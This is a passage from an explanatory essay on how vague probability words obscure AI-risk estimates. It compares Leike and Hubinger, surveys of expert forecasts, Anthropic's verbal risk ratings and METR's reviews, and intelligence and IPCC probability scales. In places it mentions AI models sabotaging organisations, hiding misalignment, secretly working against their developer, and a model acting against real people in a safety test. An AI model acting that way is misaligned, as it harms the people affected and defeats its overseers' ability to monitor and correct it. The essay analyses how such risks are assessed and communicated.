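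The two headlines do not contradict each other. Leike even calls the alignment of such systems "the hard problem" and says that "to this day it is an unsolved problem", which is almost Hubinger's title. Hubinger also thanks Leike, among others, for comments on his post, so the two had discussed the subject.

Some disagreement may remain even after the ban. Leike still argues, as he did in 2023, that people don't have to align superintelligence directly, because if humans could work out how, an AI researcher of human ability could too. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" but thinks people still need to work on the most difficult parts themselves. He argues that automation will be gradual and leave much of the work to humans, that the AI researcher must itself be aligned, and that a race between developers might not leave enough time at the end. Leike worries about time as well, so this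 could be a difference of emphasis, though it could lead them to spend a research budget quite differently.

Leike and Hubinger also draw different lessons from the progress of 2025. Leike calls it "solid evidence" that developers can keep misalignment under control as training grows. Hubinger thinks researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, because misaligned models have mostly revealed their misalignment in reasoning that people can read. Success with these models is weaker evidence that developers could control models that are better at hiding it.

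A question without any of the banned words would show whether Leike and Hubinger disagree. If Anthropic trained an AI alignment researcher with its present methods, what is the probability that the AI would secretly work against Anthropic? Neither of them answers this in his post. If Leike said 3% and Hubinger said 25%, they would have a real disagreement and an obvious subject for further research. If both said 10%, their posts would differ mostly in tone.

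The same test doesn't dissolve every dispute about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025, thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control, according to Transformer. MIRI's researchers write in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". We could ask both sides, without using "alignment", "solvable" or "likely", whether most people would survive if developers built superintelligence using roughly today's methods. Garriga-Alonso would presumably say yes and MIRI would say no.

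### Experts who answer in numbers

Experts disagree widely about AI risk even when they answer the same question with a number, which suggests that vague words don't cause most of the disagreement. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question described the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or higher.

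More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that experts think there is a 0.3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. That comparison is shaky because Transformer quotes Amodei's 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction.

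Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade allows a cleaner comparison with the experts' 2%. Hubinger's number should be the smaller of the two, because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe and the experts' figure covers many more years. Yet it is at least five times as large, and neither the choice of words nor the definition of the event can explain that.

The institute's strongest evidence comes from an experiment it published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups then worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds.

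Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them. They had numbers, a shared definition and plenty of chances to ask one another what they meant, so their disagreement didn't come from the meaning of "likely".

The two groups agreed much more about a broader and more distant question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore honestly say the same thing about "AI going badly" and still differ more than a hundredfold in their forecasts for this century, because the phrase leaves the event and the date vague.

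Critics doubt that numbers like these measure anything. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a figure when the question is too complicated, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data supports Hubinger's figure. If the numbers are arbitrary, the differences between them might be arbitrary too.

The objection that these numbers are arbitrary has some merit. Leike said his answer would depend on his mood, and Christiano thought he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. *The Problem* notes that Geoffrey Hinton has given both 10% and more than 50%, though the lower figure allows for other experts' opinions and the higher one is his own impression, so they aren't quite the same kind of estimate. But the variation Christiano described is only a factor of two, while the two groups in the institute's experiment differed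 by a factor of more than 160. Those groups' estimates also barely moved after weeks spent with people who held the opposite view, whereas arbitrary numbers probably would have changed.

Words can make a disagreement like this look much smaller. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% might call it "a remote chance", but the median participant in Kucharski's quiz read that phrase as 5%. A reader who did the same would think a concerned expert's estimate of 20% was four times the sceptic's, when it is about 167 times. The gap in percentage points only shrinks from about 20 to 15, so the simple model misses most of the loss. For very small probabilities, ratios are a better measure of what readers fail to learn, since a 5% risk could justify precautions that a 0.12% risk would not.

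Among people who take the risk seriously, vague words can hide disagreement. David Dalrymple's estimate of extinction from AI is 5–8%, Hubinger's is more than 10%, and Shlegeris gave 20% for a broader disaster within a year. These figures span about 15 points, less than the average distance between two people's readings of "could happen". If all three had used that phrase, readers would have had little chance of ranking their estimates correctly.

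Even when people see the numbers, they can perceive more disagreement than there is. Transformer presented Dalrymple's 5–8% as a reassuring sign because his estimate had fallen from 40–50%. Eight months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an "online panic" when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Readers reacted so differently to an 8% and a 10% chance of extinction mainly because they had compared them with different starting points.

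People who assign very different probabilities to the risk can also want the same policy. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 50% could both be in that majority. Their disagreement would start to matter when they had to decide how long the pause should last or what evidence should end it.

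## Verbal risk ratings in AI developers' safety reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own models in which the official conclusion is a probability word. Leike, Hubinger and Christiano used such words in essays, lectures and interviews, without offering them as measurements.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's models as of summer 2025. They used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a misaligned AI system, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4.

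Rating a risk as very low but not negligible implies an upper and a lower limit without giving a number for either. A negligible risk is small enough to ignore, but when the outcome is a catastrophe, some readers would ignore one chance in a thousand while others would worry about one in a million. Surveys of ordinary usage don't help, because Duan and colleagues' readers put "very low chance" at 14% and "non-negligible chance" at 60%, and Anthropic presumably meant neither figure.

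Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first under a rewritten version of the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Its summary rated four risks:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage an organisation that relies on them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development in key fields | Very low |
| AI helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
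| AI helps people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic had dropped the word "completely" from its sabotage rating since October. It may have meant that the risk had increased slightly, since "not negligible" strictly implies more risk than "not completely negligible", and the company's best model was more capable by then. An editor may also have cut the word for brevity.

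Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had rated three of the four "very low". In that sentence "low" means small in general, while in the table it is a step above "very low". Bowman and colleagues had also mixed the two uses. They called the overall risk "very low" but described several separate routes to it as having "similar but low levels" of risk, which is impossible on a strict scale because the overall risk can't be smaller than the risk from any one route.

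In June, Anthropic (2026) treated the difference between "low" and "very low" risk as a matter of fact when it corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A system card is the document the company publishes alongside a new model. The correction changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Seven weeks later, on 14 August, a new Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This was the same word the uncorrected summary had used, so anyone who had relied on that summary would have thought that nothing had changed.

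### A scale without numbers

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's web page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary gives no probability for any of its four ratings. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires each report to contain an "overall risk assessment". Its rules for these reports don't list the permitted ratings or explain how "very low" differs from "low".

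The same policy is exact about other things. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Another is that AI progress doubles in speed, which a footnote illustrates with a developer whose effective computing power would grow 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. The February report gives a rise of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the danger of a global catastrophe. That rise is proportional, though, and the definition doesn't include a starting probability, so a 50% rise could be from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%.

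The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and quantifies severe harm with figures such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two labels describe what a model could help someone do, not a probability. A model could therefore have a "High" capability under OpenAI's scheme and pose a "very low" risk under Anthropic's.

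Some of Anthropic's obligations under its own policy depend on words the policy doesn't define, including "plausible" and "high", which has no set probability. The policy calls for stronger precautions against misalignment once it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a "high" risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors would impose that risk anyway, it must also publish an analysis of those competitors. If that justification plays a major part in the decision, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

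The ratings also inform cost-benefit judgments. Anthropic wrote in February that, given the low risks, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives at a probability of 0.01% and 10 million at 1%. People could reasonably call either probability "very low", but they would need to expect far greater benefits to accept the 1% risk.

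### What METR agreed to

The research organisation METR has reviewed several of these reports, with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) words the same verdict in two ways. In the executive summary, METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "is low". In the body, it agrees that the risk from Opus 4 is "very low", then a few lines later gives the report's key conclusion as "low".

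METR's reviewers almost certainly used the two phrases interchangeably, as Anthropic does. But if they would have accepted either one, their agreement with "very low" rules out less than it appears to.

The missing scale also makes it harder to decide which errors matter. METR grades an issue as critical if it would make the reviewers significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Suppose they found a mistake that had made a risk of 0.5% look like 0.01%. If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the conclusion is still true and the mistake isn't critical, even though the risk is 50 times larger than Anthropic thought. The same mistake would be critical if "very low" ended at 0.1%, because the conclusion would then be false.

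Reviewers can judge the evidence and reasoning without any scale, as METR did in May 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's February chapter on automated research. The chapter relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. The reviewers thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and they noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, they would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low", but they accepted the rating because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

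Two months earlier, METR (2026) had agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR thus kept its confidence, meaning how well founded the judgement was, separate from the risk rating.

These reviews cannot show that METR and Anthropic agree on the size of the risk. If Anthropic's staff privately put it at 0.05% and METR's reviewers at 2%, both could have approved the same words. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 40, but a document meant to provide an independent check would not reveal it. Sherman Kent found this kind of hidden disagreement on his Board.

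Readers who see both Anthropic and METR rate a risk "very low" may also think it smaller than either rating alone would suggest. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that when two advisers each give a probability of 60%, people tend to settle near 60%, but when both say "likely", people tend to conclude that the event is very likely. Low ratings may work the same way. A second opinion can justify a lower estimate if the second adviser has evidence the first one lacked, but METR worked largely from Anthropic's evidence, so readers may lower their estimates more than its agreement justifies.

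### The rise from "very low" to "low"

Press reports explained the August change in different ways. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company raised its estimate and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) names the main one, the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and concludes that the company "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". (There was no number to raise.)

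According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned that its claims made the risk "very low" but that it would call the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty". This combines likelihood and confidence in a single word, and American intelligence agencies have an official rule against doing so. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the estimated likelihood changed or the confidence in that estimate did.

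Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. If the company sees a 5% chance of such a flaw, its overall estimate of the risk should be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. If the incidents then lead it to raise the chance of a flaw to 20%, its estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%, roughly three times as high even though the argument is unchanged. This would also reconcile the press reports, since the incidents would be new evidence about how far to trust the argument.

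Anthropic may instead have still thought 0.35% the best estimate and raised its rating one step as a safety margin. The phrase "abundance of caution" in thezvi's account of the decision suggests this. If so, "low" overstates the company's estimate of the risk, and readers who add their own margin will allow for the same uncertainty twice.

Anthropic seems to have treated uncertainty differently in the chapter on automated research. According to Axios, it wrote there that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Yet rud.is reports that the rating "stays at" low. If so, lower confidence led Anthropic to raise the rating for the other risk but not for this one. This is uncertain, because the February table had rated automated research "very low". Either the rating rose and the blogger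 overlooked it, or "low" was again being used as a general word for small.

In February, Anthropic had worded such a judgement more clearly, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The phrase is vague about both likelihood and confidence, but it states them separately, so a reader can notice if one of them changes.

### Multiplying "low" by "low"

Unlike earlier reports, the August report also combines its verbal ratings in a calculation. According to thezvi, Anthropic divides the misalignment risk into parts and treats each part as the product of three quantities: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then argues for verbal ratings of most of these quantities, such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and derives the overall rating from them.

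Breaking a risk into factors is standard and often useful. Anyone can multiply numerical factors and check the result, but there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low", so each reader has to supply numbers or guess.

In four experiments published in 2021, David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues asked people to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Some participants received the probabilities as words and others as numbers, and those who received words were less accurate. This is unsurprising, since schools teach people to multiply numbers but not phrases such as "unlikely" and "quite unlikely".

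Misreadings also grow when people multiply. Suppose a report rates the three factors "low", "low" and "somewhat low", and to keep the arithmetic simple, treat all three as probabilities:

| Reader | "Low" | "Low" | "Somewhat low" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 15% | 0.006% |

The second reader's risk is about 1 in 17,000, fifty times smaller than the first reader's 1 in 333. Yet the two readers differ only by a factor of five on "low" and a factor of two on "somewhat low", which are modest gaps compared with those in Kucharski's quiz. "Low" appears twice and each reader gives it the same value both times, so that word alone accounts for a factor of 25. The differences can't partly cancel, as errors in opposite directions do when someone multiplies several uncertain numbers.

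A report that multiplies probabilities together needs a word for the result, and English has too few words for small probabilities. If "low" means 10%, Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule puts "very low" at 5%. But two factors of 10% multiply to 1%, and three to 0.1%. If the report calls either result "very low", many readers will think the risk is half as large as "low", when the calculated risk is a tenth or a hundredth as large.

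Factors can also depend on one another, which a list of ratings doesn't show. Suppose safeguards fail 30% of the time in general but 80% of the time when nobody has noticed the problem. Multiplying by "somewhat low" uses the general figure, which is wrong if the first two factors describe an unnoticed problem. In that case, the first reader's product should be 0.8%. Thezvi makes this objection to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread but unknown misalignment. He argues that if the misalignment is still unknown, the company probably hasn't stopped it.

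Several factors may even rest on the same assumption. Thezvi reports that Anthropic concedes many of its later claims would fail if its first claim, that its models are unlikely to be capable of strong covert action, were false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this first claim is false, and that each of the three factors would then be 50%. Their product would be 12.5%, which adds 0.1 × 12.5%, or 1.25 percentage points, to the total. That is about four times the first reader's whole estimate and 200 times the second's. Most of the risk would come from the possibility that the assumption is wrong, and readers could not tell this from the three separate ratings.

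Verbal ratings are also hard to add. METR accepted in its 2025 review that if each of nine pathways contributes a low risk, the overall risk is low. Whether that follows depends on what number "low" stands for. If it means 0.01%, the total is at most 0.09%, which few people would dispute is low, but if it means 1%, the total could reach 9%. The total also can't be smaller than any of its parts. The August report separately gives a "low" rating to the risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. As thezvi points out, the overall rating must then be at least "low", so on a strict scale the extra uncertainty wasn't needed to raise it.

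### The case for stopping at a word

Anthropic has reasons to leave out numbers. There are no past cases to count, and the available substitutes are poor. METR's objections to the staff survey would apply equally to any percentage calculated from it, and a figure such as 0.3% might suggest more precision than anyone has. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" partly to make clear that they weren't claiming to have reached "a specific pre-determined level of risk".

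The reports also explain their reasoning at length, which has helped their critics. METR could find the miscounted survey answer, and thezvi could accept one claim and reject the next, because Anthropic had written out its argument. They could have done neither with only a figure such as "0.3%". rud.is calls the ratings the "least interesting content" in the August report and recommends the report's accounts of particular incidents, which give details that someone could prove wrong.

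That defence works for people who read all 186 pages, but most will see the rating in a news story, as Axios' readers did, without the argument that gives it meaning. Even someone who reads the argument and agrees with every step may not know whether "very low" means 1% or 0.001%.

Anthropic's cost-benefit judgement suggests that its staff know more about the risk than their ratings convey. To decide that the benefits of the company's work outweighed a "low" risk of catastrophe, they must have ruled out some probabilities as too high, since hardly anyone would accept a 20% risk for those benefits. They may not have a best estimate they could defend, but they could still publish the highest probability at which they would have made the same decision.

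## Vocabularies with fixed numerical meanings

Anthropic could give "very low" a definite meaning by publishing a defined vocabulary, a list that matches each of its ratings to a range of probabilities. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have used such lists for years. A writer chooses the word whose range contains their probability estimate, and a reader can look up that range in the same list.

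A fixed vocabulary can help writers even if readers never see it. Two members of Kent's Board accepted "serious possibility" to describe the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia, although one put them at 20% and the other at 80%. With defined terms, they would have needed different words, and their disagreement would probably have emerged before the estimate was issued.

### Kent's table and the "poets"

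Kent and Max Foster drew up their list after the Yugoslav estimate. They first chose eleven phrases that seemed to express different strengths of belief, and attached a number to each. This failed because the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them anyway. On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and allowed only five levels. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

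They kept "possible" off this scale. Kent reserved it for important developments whose odds nobody could estimate, such as a decision that a foreign government might not have made yet. Calling such a development possible would alert readers to plan for it. To protect this meaning, he ruled that nobody should modify the word. "Serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" hint at odds without giving them, and they make it harder to tell what analysts can estimate from what they can't. Under Kent's scheme, his 65% estimate for Yugoslavia should have been called "probable".

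The rule only works for readers who know it. Most people who read "possible" on its own attach a number to it anyway, some near zero and some near 50%. Intelligence officers also disagreed about the word. Photo-interpreters called an identification "possible" when it was more likely than any other they had considered. Kent would have called such an identification "probable".

A few of Kent's colleagues liked the table enough to paste it on their office walls, but many laughed at it. The most determined opponents, whom Kent disparagingly called the "poets", objected on literary grounds. They thought a writer on human affairs could convey only a general sense, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for hunches too weakly supported to count as "probable". Kent disagreed, but he conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however hard the writer works to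 express it.

Other obstacles were practical. Five phrases were too few for readable prose, so writers used synonyms, and a table listing them all would probably not have fitted inside the back cover of an estimate. No one was in a position to tell the Director of Central Intelligence that the wording of his revision was not on the list. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and tried to win over colleagues one at a time.

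Kent also noted in a footnote that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important should, by the table, write "improbable" or "unlikely", which he thought would sound much more negative than the analyst intended. No table of this kind can solve this problem, because assigning a number to "unlikely" doesn't change the word's directionality.

### Four lists side by side

American intelligence agencies now have the official vocabulary that Kent gave up on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, defines it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive also requires agencies to train analysts every year and to review their reports against its standards. British analysts use a "Probability Yardstick", set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Mastrandrea, Field and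 colleagues (2010) defined seven main terms for the IPCC in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| | Kent, 1964 (%) | Directive 203 (%) | UK yardstick (%) | IPCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Almost certain: 87–99 | Almost certain: 95–99 | Almost certain: 95 to under 100 | Virtually certain: 99–100 |
| | – | Very likely: 80–95 | Highly likely: 80–90 | Very likely: 90–100 |
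| | Probable: 63–87 | Likely: 55–80 | Likely: 55–75 | Likely: 66–100 |
| Middle | Chances about even: 40–60 | Roughly even chance: 45–55 | Realistic possibility: 40 to under 50 | About as likely as not: 33–66 |
| | Probably not: 20–40 | Unlikely: 20–45 | Unlikely: 25–35 | Unlikely: 0–33 |
| | – | Very unlikely: 5–20 | Highly unlikely: 10–20 | Very unlikely: 0–10 |
| Lowest | Almost certainly not: 2–12 | Almost no chance: 1–5 | Remote chance: above 0 to 5 | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1 |
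| How the ranges meet | Two gaps | They adjoin | Gaps throughout | They overlap |
| Confidence | No scale | Kept in a separate sentence | Separate rating | Separate scale |

An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". In Kent's table, 40% is on the border between "probably not" and "chances about even". A reader who knows only one of these lists can therefore misread a report that uses another.

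The British yardstick leaves gaps between neighbouring terms. An analyst who thinks the chance is 38% has to round it to 35% or 40%, which loses little, because hardly anyone can judge such chances to within three points. But one of the gaps runs from 50% to 55%, so the yardstick has no term for an even chance, such as Christiano's "something like a coin flip". Directive 203 leaves no gaps, but its ranges share end points, so an analyst may call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

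The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it covers everything that "very likely" covers. This suits evidence that gives a lower bound but no upper bound. Scientists who are sure that a probability is at least 70%, but can't tell whether it is 75% or 97%, can call the outcome "likely". An American analyst in the same position would have to choose among three terms. The drawback is that readers expect a writer to use the strongest word that fits. They will assume that a writer who meant 95% would have written "very likely", and conclude that "likely" stops at 90%. Wintle and colleagues point out that the IPCC's intended meaning is not the intuitive one.

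The lists also differ in how finely they divide the extremes, which matters most for catastrophes. Directive 203 has no word for anything below 1%. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%, which includes both the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a chance forty times as large. The IPCC would call the first "exceptionally unlikely" and the second "very unlikely". The European Food Safety Authority divides the top of the scale more finely still, with separate terms for 90–95%, 95–99% and 99–100%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. None of these lists distinguishes one chance in two hundred from one in a million.

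All three modern lists separate likelihood from confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write that an attack is likely, then add in a new sentence that confidence is low because the judgement is based on a single source. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing.

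The IPCC grades confidence in five steps, from "very low" to "very high", according to the evidence and how well it agrees. Its authors should generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. When they know too little to assign even a confidence level, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to describe the evidence itself, for instance as "limited evidence, low agreement". Kent wanted "possible" to serve this purpose, but readers are less likely to mistake a description of the evidence for a probability. The guidance also forbids authors from using "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

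The distinction between confidence and likelihood is hard to maintain in practice. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, cites criticism that authors had applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. "Very low confidence", which describes the evidence, sounds similar to "very unlikely", which describes the event.

Analysts may also ignore a list altogether. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used Directive 203's framework. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without meaning particular ranges. If this is typical, a reader who looks up "likely" and finds 55–80% will wrongly assume that the writer meant that range.

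The same author would cut the seven categories to four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But Directive 203 requires that precision only at the two ends of its scale, and its other ranges are 10 to 25 points wide. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. One of the four categories would be "possible", defined as 30–50%, a use of the word that Kent spent years trying to prevent.

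### Readers of the IPCC's reports

A list can also fail when writers follow it exactly. In a 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people in and around the University of Illinois thirteen sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants marked their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. One group had no guide, while another saw the IPCC's table at the start and could reopen it at any time.

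The table made very little difference. The IPCC defined "very likely" as more than 90%, but only 6% of the people who had the table gave a range within that definition, compared with 3% of those who did not. A quarter of participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The IPCC defined "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but the median best estimate in these two groups was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

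Some of the trouble with the negative words may come from double negatives in the sentences. The researchers had rewritten several statements to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of the six sentences with these words ended up with two negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A participant who missed the second negative might have answered 95% instead of 5%. Because the researchers averaged each person's answers for a word, one such mistake could turn 5% into 35%. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, which counts against this explanation.

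Two further groups read sentences with a number or range in brackets beside the probability word. This helped more than the table did. The share of best estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%. That median is still well above the IPCC's limit of 10%, so at least half of these participants gave a number higher than the range printed in front of them.

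The same thing happened in other countries. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, and adding numbers in brackets doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. The numbers also made readings more similar across languages, which is useful because governments read the IPCC's reports in translation.

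### Where readers see the definition

The IPCC's overlapping ranges may have confused people, so these results don't show how well a simpler list would do. Wintle and colleagues tested Directive 203, whose ranges don't overlap, on the 924 people who read statements from American intelligence reports. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats: no guide, a link to the full table, a range that popped up when the mouse was held over the word, or a range in brackets, as in "unlikely (20–45%)".

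The main measure was how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. In the researchers' example, a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, but the directive defines it as 5–20%. The ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 (1% to 20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 52.6%. If the ranges don't touch, the score is negative, and it falls as they move further apart.

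| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Bracketed number | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score penalizes people who give narrow ranges. Someone who thinks "likely" means 62–68% has understood Directive 203, but scores only 24% because their range covers 6 of the 25 points between 55% and 80%. The last column of the table better shows how often readers get roughly the right idea. By that measure, bracketed numbers cut the share of wrong answers from 41% to 18%, while the linked table and the pop-up reduced it only slightly.

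Most participants who could look up the definitions didn't. Only 47% of those with the linked table opened it at all, and they did so for about two of the eight statements. Averaged over everyone with the table, that is roughly one statement in eight, the same rate Budescu and colleagues had found in an earlier online survey. The pop-up took less effort, and the 46% who said they used it did so for about four or five statements, but about three-quarters of the statements still went unchecked. The researchers had told these volunteers about the guide, so someone skimming a news story about an official report will presumably look things up less often.

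People who used the guides did somewhat better, with an average overlap of 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, but both figures are far below the 66% for brackets. Some of that improvement may reflect the kind of person who checks a definition, since participants who were better with numbers also matched the official ranges more closely. A definition helps readers only if they see it, and printing it beside the word every time is the reliable way to make sure they do.

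Readers don't always follow a term's numerical definition, even when they can see it. The question was what the authors meant, so anyone in the bracket group could have scored 100% by copying the numbers on the screen. Yet almost one in five of the group's best estimates fell outside the printed range. As in the climate studies, readers placed the extreme terms closer to 50% than their definitions do, though the effect was weaker. They placed "likely" and "unlikely" further from 50%. Across all the formats, their average was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", compared with official midpoints of 67.5% and 32.5%.

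Both shifts make sense if readers mix the official meaning with their own. People usually read "likely" as about 75%, which is below the middle of the IPCC's 66–100% range and above the middle of the directive's 55–80% range. Mixing would therefore make climate readers' estimates too low and intelligence readers' estimates too high. Official definitions at the ends of a scale are usually more extreme than everyday usage, so mixing the two will nearly always make a very small risk look larger and a near-certainty look less certain.

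How the bracketed range is written also affects how people interpret the word. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less moderate readings when they saw both ends of a range, as in "0–33%", than when they saw only a limit, as in "<33%". Budescu and colleagues suggested that the IPCC keep its words but narrow the ranges where the evidence allows, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". Participants who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, and these stayed within the IPCC's limits 39% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw the standard ranges.

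Organisations often resist putting numbers in their sentences, but this resistance can fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that included numbers for eight years from 2004, writing for instance that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts first worried that readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically, but they got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the judgements because of them. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which words with numerical ranges in brackets, and ranges alone, both conveyed the official meanings in NATO's list better than words alone.

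### Definitions built from ordinary usage

If readers won't give up their own meanings, an organisation could adopt those meanings as its official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). The simpler one collects the numbers that many people think best fit two neighbouring words, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and plots how often each number occurs for each word. The border between the words goes where the two plots cross. The other method averages people's membership functions for each word and puts the border where the average curves for neighbouring words cross.

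The researchers built both versions from the answers of about 340 Americans, then checked them against British and Australian readings of IPCC sentences. Only 27% of the British readings and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges. The version built from membership functions captured 50% and 45%, and the simpler version 44% and 41%. Both did better than the IPCC's ranges even though the participants could consult the IPCC's table and not the new ones. But some of the gain comes from using wider ranges. The new range for "very likely" is 75–100%, which is two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's.

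The new list defines "likely" as 40–75%, so a scientist who followed it could call an outcome likely while thinking that it probably won't happen. The range extends below 50% because the list covers only the four words that the IPCC uses most, which leaves "likely" and "unlikely" to divide the centre of the scale between them. Budescu later recommended keeping all seven of the IPCC's terms and redrawing their boundaries so that they no longer overlap, which would presumably put "likely" back above 50%.

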